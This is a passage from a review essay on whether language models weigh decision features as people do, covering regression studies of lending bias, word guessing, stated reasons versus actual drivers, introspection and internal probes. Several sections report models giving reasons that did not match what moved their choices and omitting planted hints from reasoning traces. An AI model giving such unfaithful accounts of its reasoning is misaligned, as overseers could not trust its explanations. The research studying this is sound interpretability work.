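Lerman and Dover conclude that the models have stronger and more systematic demographic biases than people. The clearest case is age in the loan scenario, where all five models lent far more to a 60-year-old than to a 20-year-old with the same ratings. People lent slightly less to the older applicant, a difference that could be due to chance. All five models also lent more to men. Four of them lent significantly more to Jewish applicants than to Christian ones, and two lent significantly less to Muslims.

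For sex, though, the evidence that people are less biased is weak. People lent men $4,300 less, while GPT-5 lent them $5,400 more, so the differences are similar in size. Only GPT-5's is statistically significant, but its regression used over 1,700 answers, compared with 201 for people. In the donation scenario, people gave men about $980 less and 60-year-olds about $1,040 more. GPT-5's differences were in the same directions but much smaller ($26 and $107). None of the demographic effects for people was significant in either scenario, but the sample was too small to show whether people treat the groups equally.

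Demographic effects were mostly small for the manager, the guide and the babysitter. One exception was a Gemini Flash model, which would have joined a trip for about 18 fewer days if the guide was aged 60 rather than 20. Lerman and Dover used different versions of Gemini in different scenarios, so some differences between scenarios may come from the version.

These results also make it less likely that safety training generally stops models from using protected characteristics. The models in Weller and Barkett's credit study gave little weight to sex and foreign-worker status, but all five models in Lerman and Dover's study lent more to men. The prompts may have contributed to this difference. Weller and Barkett gave models a formal profile with 20 features, whereas Lerman and Dover described a friend in a few sentences, starting with age, sex and religion.

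### Guessing what a word means

Researchers have used similar regressions for judgments about language, where people often cannot say what guided them. In *Iconicity in Large Language Models*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2025) studied *iconicity*, a resemblance between a word's form and its meaning. They prompted GPT-4, once in Czech and once in German, to invent words for 68 meanings in the language of a fictional tribe, so that the sound of each word would suggest its meaning. For "movement", it produced "looana".

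The 672 participants, who spoke Czech or German, saw two words of their own language and two invented words in each trial and had to match them. Guessing would get 50 per cent right. People got 66 to 73 per cent right, depending on their language and the set of words, and GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 75 to 82 per cent right. In an earlier study with the same method, Czech speakers scored 57 per cent for Turkish and 61 per cent for Hindi.

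Marklová and colleagues then fitted logistic regressions to find what led to correct matches. One feature was *length agreement*, which is positive when the correct match pairs the longer invented word with the longer real one. Two others measured how similar the words sounded. These three features had the most influence on both people and models, except in a few groups where one of the sound measures had no significant effect. For the models, length agreement was the strongest feature in every case.

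Some people and models also had preferences unrelated to meaning. The models tended to match the first real word with the first invented word, while people tended to match it with the second.

Marklová and colleagues standardized the features, which normally means subtracting the average from each one. The constant in each regression then mainly reflects how often a group was right on a typical trial. A group that is right 80 per cent of the time will have a constant of about 1.4, the natural logarithm of 80/20, even if the three features explain all of its success. The large constants they found therefore don't directly support their inference that many influences are missing from their list.

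Individual words provide better evidence. The same words tended to be easy for both models, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.73 for the two sets of words. Czech and German speakers agreed less, at 0.46 and 0.55. Correlations between people and models ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and most were lower than those between the two groups of people. The exception was the Czech-prompted words, on which GPT-4 and Czech speakers agreed slightly more than Czech and German speakers did. The models may share some cue that people use less, or combine the same cues differently. The models were also told to think about the sound of each word before answering, and people were not.

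### Guessing what a question means

*Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) examines how people and models work out the unstated alternative in a "why" question, which philosophers call its *foil*. For example, when someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he supposedly answered that this was where the money was. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the question was why he robbed anything at all.

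Researchers wrote 15 short stories. In one, Sally opens a window in a hot room, although she could have turned on the air conditioning, and someone asks why she opened the window. About 50 people chose which of three options the questioner meant. Three other groups of about 50 read the same stories. One group said what could happen next, before learning what Sally did. Another said which alternative was closest to what happened, and the third said what could have happened instead.

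Each feature is the share of one of these other groups that chose a given alternative. Judgements of what could have happened instead, which Besch and Gerstenberg call *hindsight expectation*, explained 67 per cent of the variation in people's choices of foil, compared with 37 per cent for closeness and 33 per cent for prior expectation. Hindsight expectation may have explained more partly because of the wording, since asking what could have happened instead is similar to asking which alternative the questioner had in mind.

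Four models answered all four questions 50 times per story. Hindsight expectation explained 37 per cent of the variation in GPT-5.2's choices of foil, 31 per cent in Llama 3.1 70B's and less in those of two smaller models. In a stricter test, Besch and Gerstenberg used each feature to predict the probability of each individual choice. Hindsight expectation predicted people's choices much better than assigning each option a probability of one in three, but all three features predicted the models' choices worse than that.

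Yet Llama's most frequent answer matched people's in 12 of the 15 stories, and GPT-5.2's matched in 10, compared with about five expected by chance. These answers suggest that the two larger models often interpreted the question as people did. But their own statements about what could have happened instead did not reliably predict which foil they chose.

This failure may come partly from how little a model's answers vary. Fifty runs of one model may all choose the same option, which fifty people rarely do. If a model nearly always names one alternative in hindsight and nearly always chooses another as the foil, the strict test heavily penalizes the confident wrong prediction, and a few such stories can outweigh many that were predicted correctly.

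Comparing the models' choices with people's shows the same effect. Besch and Gerstenberg made this comparison using *cross-entropy*, a score that is lower when the model gives more probability to the answers people chose. Llama scored 1.65 and GPT-5.2 scored 1.75, while one half of the people predicted the other half with a score of 0.86. A program that gave all three options equal probability, whatever the question, would score 1.10, better than either model.

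Researchers could use people's answers about what could have happened instead to predict the models' choices of foil. If these predictions were accurate, the models' choices would follow human expectations even though the models' own answers about expectations did not.

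## Do the reasons a model gives match the features that move its choices?

The bank manager could ask Irene why she refused someone instead of running a regression on her decisions about invented applicants. This would be faster, since she could answer in seconds and estimating her weights takes many decisions. A language model also gives reasons when asked, and in thinking mode it writes them out before each answer. An auditor could read these reasons case by case and might find considerations that nobody had thought to code as features.

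But a reason can be sensible and still have had no effect on the choice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which the example questions in a prompt always listed the correct answer first. Models followed this pattern when answering, but generally gave other reasons when asked to explain their answers. In another experiment, researchers put hints about the answer in the prompt. Models used the hints, but mentioned them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

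We can check stated reasons against regression weights because the weights come from the choices alone. If Irene says she looks mainly at income but her approvals follow debt, something is wrong with her explanation or with the regression.

### Naming the attribute that mattered most

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) ran this check on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without thinking. Every question offered two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. In the drug questions, the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the model had to choose the drug that would most improve patients' outcomes over five years. Other questions concerned public policies and software. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so the model always faced a trade-off. It gave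 its choice and named the most important attribute for that choice, for example "A. Safety".

For each topic and each version of a model, Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to 4,800 choices. They coded each attribute's levels as −1, 0 and 1, so the difference $d_f$ between two options on an attribute runs from −2 to 2. An attribute's contribution to a choice is its weight times this difference, $b_f d_f$. The leading attribute is the one that contributes most to the option the regression predicts. They then used new questions to compare the leading attribute with the one the model named.

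The table works through an invented pair of policies with the weights of Qwen3-14B without thinking, scaled to add up to 1.

| Attribute | Policy A | Policy B | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | medium | low | 1 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| Compliance | high | low | 2 | 0.223 | 0.446 |
| Safety | low | high | −2 | 0.216 | −0.432 |
| Ease of implementation | medium | medium | 0 | 0.162 | 0 |

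The contributions add up to 0.413, so the regression predicts policy A, ignoring any preference for one label. Compliance is the leading attribute even though effectiveness has a larger weight, because the policies differ by two levels on compliance and only one on effectiveness. If the model answers "A. Effectiveness", this counts as a mismatch, which is harsh because the two contributions are nearly equal. The model may also have named the attribute that matters most in its choices generally rather than in this one.

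### How often the reasons matched

The regressions predicted 80.4 per cent of the models' new choices, compared with 69.2 per cent for a rule that weighs all attributes equally. The attribute a model named was the leading one in 61.0 per cent of cases. This rate ranged from 36.8 per cent on software for GPT-5-nano without thinking to 85.2 per cent on policy for GPT-5-mini with thinking.

Some of the mismatches arise because two attributes contribute almost equally to a choice. Freedman and Toni also identified the attribute that contributed most to the option the model actually chose. The model named a different attribute 42 per cent of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, and 11 per cent of the time in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

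The 61 per cent match rate also reflects the regression's mistakes. When the regression predicts the wrong option, its leading attribute favours the option that the model rejected, so a model that names an attribute in favour of its actual choice cannot match it. If models always named such an attribute, all the matches would come from the 80.4 per cent of cases that the regression predicted correctly, and the match rate within those cases would be 61.0/80.4, or 76 per cent.

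However, even a poor guess would often match, because usually only one or two of the four attributes favour the chosen option. If Freedman and Toni drew the levels at random, a program that picked any attribute favouring the chosen option would match in roughly 60 to 65 per cent of the correctly predicted cases. The models' reasons were somewhat more informative than such a guess. GPT-5-nano's worst result, about 43 per cent on the same basis, is well below that range. The model may have named an attribute that sounds important for software whether or not the two options differed much on it.

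Freedman and Toni also asked each model, in a fresh session, to score how decisive each difference between the options was, without choosing between them. The attribute with the strongest score was the leading one in 61.3 per cent of cases. The reason a model gave with its choice was therefore no better a guide to what had moved the choice than its scores for the same pair in a separate session.

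Thinking raised the match rate for both GPT-5 models and for Qwen on all three topics. The match rate fell for Ministral, but its thinking version is a separately trained model whose choices were also harder to predict.

### Irrelevant attributes and missing ones

In two control experiments, Freedman and Toni replaced the drugs' durability with the symmetry of their packaging or the thickness of their labels' borders. Models named these attributes in at most 0.3 per cent of answers, and the attributes ranked first in the regressions in at most 1.6 per cent. The choices and the stated reasons therefore both depended on what the attributes meant. This is only weak evidence of self-knowledge, since anyone can guess that a label's border does not affect a patient's health.

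A more demanding test, called *occlusion*, removes an attribute from both options' descriptions or sets it to medium in both. Freedman and Toni used it on 314 cases in which the attribute a model named differed from the one the regression identified as most influential for its choice. If the regression was right, hiding its attribute should change the choice more often than hiding the one the model named.

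| Attribute hidden | Choice changed after removal | Choice changed after setting both to medium |
|---|---|---|
| Leading attribute in the regression | 59.2% | 59.6% |
| Attribute the model named | 36.0% | 30.6% |

So when a model's stated reasons and the regression disagreed, the regression was the better guide. The attributes that the models named may have had even less influence than the table suggests, because the models were not very consistent. Two answers from the same model to repeated and reordered versions of a question picked different options about 27 per cent of the time, even with nothing hidden.

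### Recognizing a feature without using it

In their credit study, Weller and Barkett also had models label how important each feature was in each case. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8 per cent of cases. Because this feature had little weight in the models' decisions, Weller and Barkett conclude that stated reasons and behaviour diverge.

The evidence for this is less clear than it looks, because Weller and Barkett don't say whether Claude's labels come from the condition with guidance or the one without. Without guidance, foreign-worker status received a 0.15 share of Claude's weights, slightly more than its 0.13 share of the target weights. Its share fell to 0.03 only when the prompt described the target weights. If the labels come from the condition without guidance, they fit Claude's decisions reasonably well. If they come from the other condition,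 Claude may have repeated the importance that the prompt gave the feature without applying it. The size of the weight is also hard to compare with a label for a single case, because a standardized weight is small when a feature hardly varies across applicants, even if the feature would strongly affect decisions about the few who differ.

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tests more directly whether a model can recognize a feature without being influenced by it. In each scenario, two sources contradict each other. One was right in seven of its last eight reports, and the other in four. In one session, the model says which source has the better record. In another, it says which report it supports. The researchers then swap the two records, leave everything else the same, and measure how much the model's choices change.

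| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

All six models could tell which source was more reliable, but reliability had almost no effect on some models' choices. GPT-5.4 responded much more strongly to whether the reports rested on independent evidence, which shifted its choices by 70 points.

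The changes in the last column don't measure how much weight a model gives to past accuracy. If the two reports are otherwise evenly matched, a model with no decision noise will switch every time, however little weight it gives to past accuracy. GPT-6 Sol's 100-point change therefore doesn't show that it gives past accuracy a lot of weight. A change of zero doesn't prove that a model ignores past accuracy, either. For example, if a model strongly prefers whichever report comes last, a weak preference for the more accurate source will never show in its choices.

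The influence of the record also depended on the prompt. Qwen3.5-27B could identify the better source all along, but swapping the records changed its choices by only 1 point at first. The effect rose to about 26 points when the researchers restated the relevant facts before the question, and to 64 when they organized the facts by source and added a rule for weighing evidence.

A reasoning trace that mentions one source's better record shows that the model picked out that feature, but not that its choice depended on it. With the planted hints, the choice did depend on the hint, but most of the traces left it out.

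### How well people know their own weights

Researchers have also doubted people's accounts of their decisions. In 1971 Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed studies that compared the weights people said they gave to cues with the weights estimated by regressing their judgments on those cues. People tended to overstate the importance of minor cues and understate how much they relied on a few major ones. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, went further and argued that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. On this view, people explain their decisions mostly by naming plausible causes, as an outsider could.

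The accounting students' success in picking out their own weights from a table of 40 sets had already suggested that people know more than this, and newer experiments give stronger evidence. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size and kitchen quality. Afterwards, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute. For each person, the researchers correlated these reports with the weights estimated from the choices. The correlations averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films.

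About half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues described the first home study to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average of only 0.44.

Older studies may have underestimated how well people know their own reasons, partly because they assumed that everyone adds up weighted attributes. Morris and colleagues fitted several decision rules to each person's choices, including rules that use only one attribute or that consider which option is better on each attribute but not by how much. The weighted sum best described only 40 per cent of participants. People were less accurate at reporting which rule they had used, with between 35 and 47 per cent describing it fully correctly, compared with 17 per cent expected from guessing.

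The researchers tested whether people had inferred their weights from their own choices by showing each participant's choices to an observer, who was paid for accurately guessing that participant's weights. The observers' guesses correlated with the fitted weights at about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the correlations for participants' own reports. Participants therefore knew something about their decisions that observers did not learn from the choices. Morris and colleagues think this knowledge probably came from introspection, but it could also be general self-knowledge, such as remembering that one has always hated small homes.

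### Giving a model weights and asking for them back

Researchers can control what a model learns about its own decisions much more tightly by training it on invented preferences. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) made up preferences for 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, was shopping for a flat, and the researchers randomly drew a weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes, including high ceilings, so he was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights.

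After this training, the models made new choices on each character's behalf, and regressions on these choices gave weights that correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate sessions, Plunkett and colleagues asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The answers correlated with the fitted weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats could not explain the result. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, because those choices weren't in the prompt.

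The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the correct weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half, where the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The models also became better at reporting weights they had not learned in the experiment, for characters that were new to them. These correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70, but this result is harder to interpret because common sense about what a character would like could guide both the choices and the reports.

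Correlations of this size may reflect the direction of a preference more than its strength. If weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, a report that gives every attribute the correct direction but the same strength correlates with them at 0.87. If only 81 per cent of the directions are correct, the correlation is still 0.54. Calculating the correlation separately for attributes that a character likes and those it dislikes would show how well the models report strength.

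An accurate report doesn't show that the model examined its own decision process. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models did this, and say the training on choices may also have taught them to describe themselves correctly. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) likewise note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge rather than monitoring of the decision as it happens. Similarly, a vegetarian can explain why they didn't order the steak because they know they don't eat meat, without having observed themselves making the choice.

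Stored self-knowledge may be good enough for an auditor as long as the weights a model gives to features stay the same. But in the shopping experiments those weights changed with the occasion, and a stored description could miss the change. Researchers may have to look inside the model to find out what a report is based on. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes checking whether the model uses some of the same internal computation to make a decision and to report on it.

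### Does poor self-report separate models from people?

In the evidence so far, models and people both report how much each feature weighs in their choices with some accuracy and considerable error, and their results overlap. The fine-tuned GPT-4o models reached about 0.75, compared with 0.57 for people choosing films and 0.80 to 0.86 for people choosing homes. Before they had practised reporting, the models did somewhat worse than people did in either task.

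These figures are not directly comparable. People had just made 100 choices and could think back to them, while the models reported their weights without access to any of their choices. Plunkett and colleagues also pooled all the characters' attributes into one correlation, while Morris and colleagues calculated one for each person. And a model acting as Macbeth is reporting the role's weights rather than its own.

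Freedman and Toni asked models to name the decisive attribute in one choice, which is a different task from reporting weights over many. They didn't test people, who might also name an attribute that matters to them in general when a different one decided the choice. Giving people the same pairs and asking for the same one-line reply would show whether their stated reasons match regressions on their choices more often than the models' do. Researchers could also repeat the observer test with models, by showing one model's choices to another and asking it to guess the first model's weights. If the guesses were as accurate as the first model's own report, the report would add nothing to what the choices reveal, whereas people's reports did add something.

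## If the weights match, is the reasoning the same?

Researchers who want to know how a model decides mostly have to work from its choices, because stated reasons can be wrong about what drove a choice. Even if the model and the people judged the same cases, the researchers allowed for noise, and the weights match, the model and the people may have reached their choices through different steps.

### Predicting a judge without copying the judge

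Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Hoffman (1960) fitted regressions to people's ratings of intelligence and sociability. One judge rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information about each. A weighted sum correlated with these ratings at 0.95, about as high as any formula could get, given how much the ratings changed when the judge saw the same profiles again days later.

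Hoffman still warned against concluding that such a judge adds up weighted scores. He gave two formulas for combining scores $X$ and $Y$ into a judgment $J$:

$J = X + Y \qquad\text{and}\qquad J = \sqrt{X^2 + Y^2 + 2XY}$

The expression under the root is $(X+Y)^2$, so the formulas give the same answer whenever the sum isn't negative. Someone who squares, multiplies and takes a root goes through different steps from someone who just adds, but their answers to such cases could never show which method each had used.

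Hoffman took the word *paramorphic* from mineralogy to describe this situation. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures, which optical tests reveal. A regression, like a chemical formula, can be correct and still leave out the structure. Hoffman did not think this made regressions useless. He defined a mental process as a function that predicts judgments from information. Two judges with the same formula have the same process by that definition, but they may have different processes if a process is a series of steps.

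One of Hoffman's examples shows how hard it is to confirm someone's reasoning steps from their judgments. A counselling psychologist, "Psychologist D", rated people's sociability from eight personality scales and explained his method in detail. For a high rating, he wanted two or three scales, such as dominance, to be well above average and abasement not to be high. Four other scales worked in pairs and mattered only when both scales in a pair were extreme. Hoffman turned this account into a formula that multiplied the paired scales and gave extra weight to extreme scores. Its predictions correlated with D's ratings at 0.88, and those of a plain weighted sum at 0.91.

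D may have thought his method was more complicated than it was, as Hoffman suggests. But Hoffman's formula included the four paired scales only as products, so it missed any effect each scale had on its own. Weighted sums also tend to match the results of rules closely.

### Adding up scores or following a rule

Suppose a bank scores each loan applicant's income and savings from 1 to 5. Maya adds the two scores and approves anyone with a total of at least 7. Tom checks each score separately and approves anyone with at least 3 on both. They disagree on only three of the 25 possible combinations of scores.

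| Income score | Savings score | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Approves | Refuses |
| 2 | 5 | Approves | Refuses |
| 3 | 3 | Refuses | Approves |

If all 25 combinations are equally common, an ordinary linear regression gives Maya a weight of 0.20 on each feature and Tom 0.18, so an extra point of income or savings raises the chance of approval by 20 percentage points with Maya and 18 with Tom. The cosine similarity between their weights is exactly 1. Among real applicants they would probably agree even more often, because people with high incomes usually have savings too.

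An interaction term is limited evidence of how someone decides, because different rules can produce one. Tom's choices produce a positive interaction between income and savings (0.09) because a good income matters to him only if the savings are good enough. Maya only adds the two, but her choices also produce a positive interaction (0.05) because her decision jumps from no to yes at a total of 7.

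Unlike Hoffman's two formulas, Maya and Tom disagree about some applicants, so a researcher can tell them apart by testing them on those applicants. Maya will accept low savings if the income is high enough, while Tom refuses an applicant with a savings score of 2 however much they earn. Psychologists call Maya's strategy *compensatory* and Tom's *non-compensatory*.

### Weak and strong equivalence

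In the 1980s the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished two ways in which a computer program could match a person. A program and a person are *weakly equivalent* if they always give the same output for the same input, and *strongly equivalent* if they also get there by the same steps, built from the same basic operations. Hoffman's formulas are only weakly equivalent. Maya and Tom are not even weakly equivalent, although their weights match almost perfectly.

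To show strong equivalence, researchers need evidence other than the answers, such as how long each decision takes. If Tom checks income first and refuses at once when it is too low, he should be quicker with those applicants, whereas Maya always looks at both scores. Timing evidence is hard to get from a language model that answers immediately, because it does about as much computation for an easy question as for a hard one of the same length.

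Researchers can also ask judges to think aloud, then convert what they say into if-then steps, a method called *process tracing*. In 1979 Hillel Einhorn, Don Kleinmuntz and Benjamin Kleinmuntz compared it with regression and argued that the two methods complement each other because they describe the same judgments at different levels of detail. On this view, equal weights on income and savings fairly summarize Tom's judgments but leave out the steps he takes to reach them.

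### People don't all use the same process

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a kidney. The participants compared pairs of patients and explained their choices. Some gave each patient points for favourable features, much as Maya would. Others ranked the features by importance, or dropped some to make the decision easier. Ten of the 20 used thresholds or otherwise gave a feature more weight at some levels than at others. Four changed their minds during the interview, and six said they were unsure of their judgments.

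Keswani and colleagues conclude that the linear models researchers usually fit to moral choices don't capture how people make them. Interviews alone are weak evidence for this, because people may describe their strategies inaccurately. But the choices that Morris and colleagues analysed also suggested that different people follow different rules.

This makes strong equivalence a very demanding standard for a model, since many pairs of people would fail it. A more useful question is whether a model decides in one of the ways people do. Comparing the model with the average person won't answer it, because the average mixes people like Maya with people like Tom.

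### Making the same mistakes

Shared mistakes are the best behavioural evidence for a shared process. Two pupils who both get a sum right may have used different methods, but if they make the same odd mistakes in the same places, a teacher will suspect that they used the same method or that one copied from the other.

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) looked for such mistakes in answers to 433 short questions about everyday events. In one, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the reader has to say whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali. The 142 participants got 71 per cent right. Of the 46 models, Google's Gemma 4 12B gave the answers most like people's, and it got 61 per cent right. Across 22 groups of questions, sorted by topic and format, the gap between Gemma's logits for the right and wrong answers correlated with people's accuracy at 0.89.

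Changing a single word could greatly change people's answers. When told that coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, 79 per cent of people said the coffee would get colder. When the coffee was changed to stew, fewer than 1 per cent said it would get colder, although the stew was also on the table. Across 96 questions with small changes like this, Gemma's answers correlated with people's accuracy at 0.40. Models' and people's answers were still related after Studdiford and Lupyan controlled for how common the word sequences were and how low a probability an older model assigned to the text.

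In a second group, people often repeated a mistake when they saw the question again, and some wrote justifications for it, so the mistakes were not just lapses of attention. In 15 of the 22 groups of questions, Gemma was about as close to individual participants as they were to each other. The two most accurate models that Studdiford and Lupyan mention, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, got 90 and 87 per cent right and were less like people, because they avoided many of people's mistakes. The argument from shared mistakes is therefore weaker for the most capable models.

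Studdiford and Lupyan then examined Gemma's *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They wrote variants of each question. Some changed the correct answer, for example by replacing "north" with "south". Others changed only a detail that shouldn't matter, for example by replacing a painting with a mountain. They then ran the original question with one head's activity copied from a variant, and measured how much the model's answer shifted. From this they identified which heads responded mostly to the details and which responded mostly to the abstract relation.

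When Studdiford and Lupyan switched off the attention heads that responded to details, Gemma's answers quickly became less like people's, more so than when they switched off random heads. Switching off the heads that responded to abstract relations had less effect than switching off random ones. They found the same result across 15 models. They conclude that these models resemble people because models and people both match patterns in the whole situation instead of applying a general rule about directions or stoves.

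If a model goes wrong on the same questions as people and responds to the same changes of wording, that is stronger evidence of shared reasoning than matching weights, since few unrelated processes would do both. But copying could also explain it. Clara, the lender who looks up similar applicants in David's files and repeats his decisions, would repeat his mistakes too. Language models are trained on text that people wrote, so they may learn which conclusions people tend to draw without learning how people reach them.

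The experiment with the heads doesn't rule this out, because it shows what makes the model resemble people, not what happens in people. Switching off the heads that responded to details also reduced the model's accuracy more than switching off random heads did, so some of the lost resemblance may come from general damage to the model.

People may also have had a good reason for their answer about the stew. A storyteller who mentions a stew and a stove normally means that someone is heating the stew. If people and models both read the story that way, they interpret language in the same way but may still reason differently about heat.

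### Is a stable pattern of choices enough?

Some philosophers would say that the steps don't matter. Freedman and Toni draw on Eric Schwitzgebel's view that whether a system has a belief depends on stable patterns in its behaviour and dispositions, not on its internal design. On this view, David believes that debt matters more than income if he reliably refuses applicants with large debts, says that debt matters more, and would act on this in new situations. The pattern that the weights describe is then part of having the belief, not just evidence of some hidden state.

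But this view requires more than matching weights. A disposition includes what David would do at the hospital branch and what he would say if asked why. Freedman and Toni could predict the models' choices fairly well, but the models often cited a different attribute as their reason. Freedman and Toni therefore credit them only with "superficial belief", a weak form of belief that applies to the kind of decision tested.

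The view is also about belief, not reasoning. Maya and Tom may both believe that income and savings matter equally, yet they decide in different ways. Someone who accepts Schwitzgebel's view can say a model and a person have the same priorities, but would need more evidence to say they take the same steps.

### Different weights don't mean a different kind of reasoning

Sun and colleagues argue in the other direction, from a mismatch in weights to a difference in reasoning. They conclude that models' decision mechanisms are "distinct from human ones" because the models' weights on price and quality mostly did not shift with the occasion as a theory of human choice predicts. They add that this holds if the theory describes people accurately, which their experiment did not test because no people took part.

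Even if the theory is right, different weights alone would not support this conclusion. Irene and David may both multiply each feature by a number, add the results and approve applicants with a high enough total. Their numbers differ, but they do the same kind of calculation. A psychologist would say that they have different priorities but the same decision mechanism.

Sun and colleagues have a somewhat better argument than this, because they tested how the weights change with the context, which is closer to a mechanism than the weights themselves. But they acknowledge that people may differ in this respect too. Their own results also make a simple division between human and non-human mechanisms unlikely. When they combined all five pairs of cues, four of the ten models showed both predicted shifts, including the versions of Qwen 3 with 8 and 32 billion parameters but not those with 4 and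 14 billion. It would be odd if two sizes of the same model family decided by a human mechanism and the other two by a different one.

To show a difference in kind, researchers would first have to show that no choice of numbers in the human formula reproduces the model's decisions. If a lender adds up weighted scores, a large enough income will make up for low savings, whatever the weights are. If a model refused the applicant at every income, describing its decisions would require a different formula, or at least an extra rule. The researchers would then have to test both formulas on new cases where their predictions differ, and check that the result holds for other wordings and isn't due to noise.

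Researchers would also have to compare the model with individual people. Tom and Maya are both people, yet their rules differ in kind. If some people decide as the model does, the model differs from most people but not from everyone. Comparing weights can also miss a difference. In the word-guessing study, much the same features had the most influence on people and models, but different words were easy for each group.

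### What a model represents and what it uses

For a person, the lens model links cues directly to the judgment, because researchers can rarely observe the steps in between. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) divides the language model's side of the lens into two stages. During *encoding*, the language model turns the cues in a text into internal activity, and during *readout*, it turns that activity into an answer. A weight near zero could therefore mean that the language model never encoded the feature, or that it encoded the feature but didn't use it.

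To tell these apart, Laubrock trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a fact about the text from the model's internal activity. The task was to decide whether a person or an AI had written a German text. He tested six open models before and after *post-training*, the stage that turns a program that continues text into an assistant. The probes distinguished the two kinds of text well, but the models did not do so in their own answers, and they often treated human texts as more likely to be AI-written than AI texts.

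Laubrock measured the answers with $d'$, the distance between the two kinds of text in the evidence behind the answers, in standard deviations. At zero, the answers don't distinguish the texts, and below zero they tend to put them the wrong way round. Post-training lowered $d'$ by 0.34 on average. It had the opposite effect on another task, in which the models had to say whether statements were true, including statements with "not" in them. The probes had perfect or near-perfect scores in every model, but several models didn't use the information the probes detected in their answers until after post-training.

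Laubrock also located the change within the models, which process a prompt in dozens of successive layers. For authorship, he combined the lower layers of one version of a model with the upper layers of another. In both models he tested this way, the parameters responsible for the change were in the early layers. He also copied the internal activity at certain words from one version into another. From about the middle layers onwards, copying the activity at words after the text, such as those of the question, carried the change over, but copying the activity at the text's own words did not. Before the middle layers, the activity at the text's own words also contributed in one of the two models. Post-training had therefore mostly changed how the models used their information about the text, and this change began early in the processing.

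Very little training could change how the model turned its encoding of a text into an answer. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the training data, the model's answers improved for newspaper and textbook passages but became worse than chance for chat messages. The results of probes on the text itself hardly changed. Two versions of a model can encode a text in almost the same way and still give opposite answers. A large difference in regression weights may therefore come from a fairly small difference inside the model.

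A probe shows only that information is present in a model's internal activity. Simple classifiers that used short word sequences could also tell the German texts apart, so it isn't surprising that this activity contains enough information to distinguish them. Both tasks also had correct answers, unlike a choice between two jars of jam.

### One scale for good and true

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, studied a later step, where the model combines the considerations into a verdict. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed 175 statements, for example that abortion should be legal. In each layer, they found the direction along which the model's internal activity varied most between statements. In layer 28 of 48, this direction accounted for 26 per cent of the variation, and a statement's position along it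 correlated with the model's answer at 0.89.

Lu and colleagues then used a technique called *steering*, pushing the activity along this direction while the model did other tasks. Steering changed whether the model rated news headlines as positive and whether it chose the word "correct" or "incorrect", but had no significant effect on choices between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana". The same direction also separated true statements about the order of the alphabet from false ones. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model places what is good and what is true on a single scale, and found a similar scale in seven other models.

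Steering also changed the reasoning that the model wrote before answering. In support of the claim that "ice" comes before "house" alphabetically, the model wrote that "i" comes before "h". In this experiment, at least, the researchers imposed the verdict and the model wrote an argument to fit it. So a reasoning trace that supports a model's choice doesn't prove that the choice came from the reasoning.

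If a model adds up considerations, as Maya does, we would expect to find a single scale. Some neuroscientists think the human brain also converts different rewards into a "common currency" to compare them. If so, people and models would have something in common that regression weights cannot show. But Tom, who never adds anything up, also has to answer yes or no, and a researcher who could record his brain might find a signal for each answer. The scale in Qwen may likewise reflect which answer the model is about to give, not how it weighed the considerations.

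The evidence that truth and value share a scale is also less precise than it looks. Lu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.995 between statements' positions on the value scale and on a separate truth scale. The statements were all clearly true or clearly false, so they form two groups. Any two scales that put these groups far apart will correlate highly, even if they have little else in common.

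### Centaur

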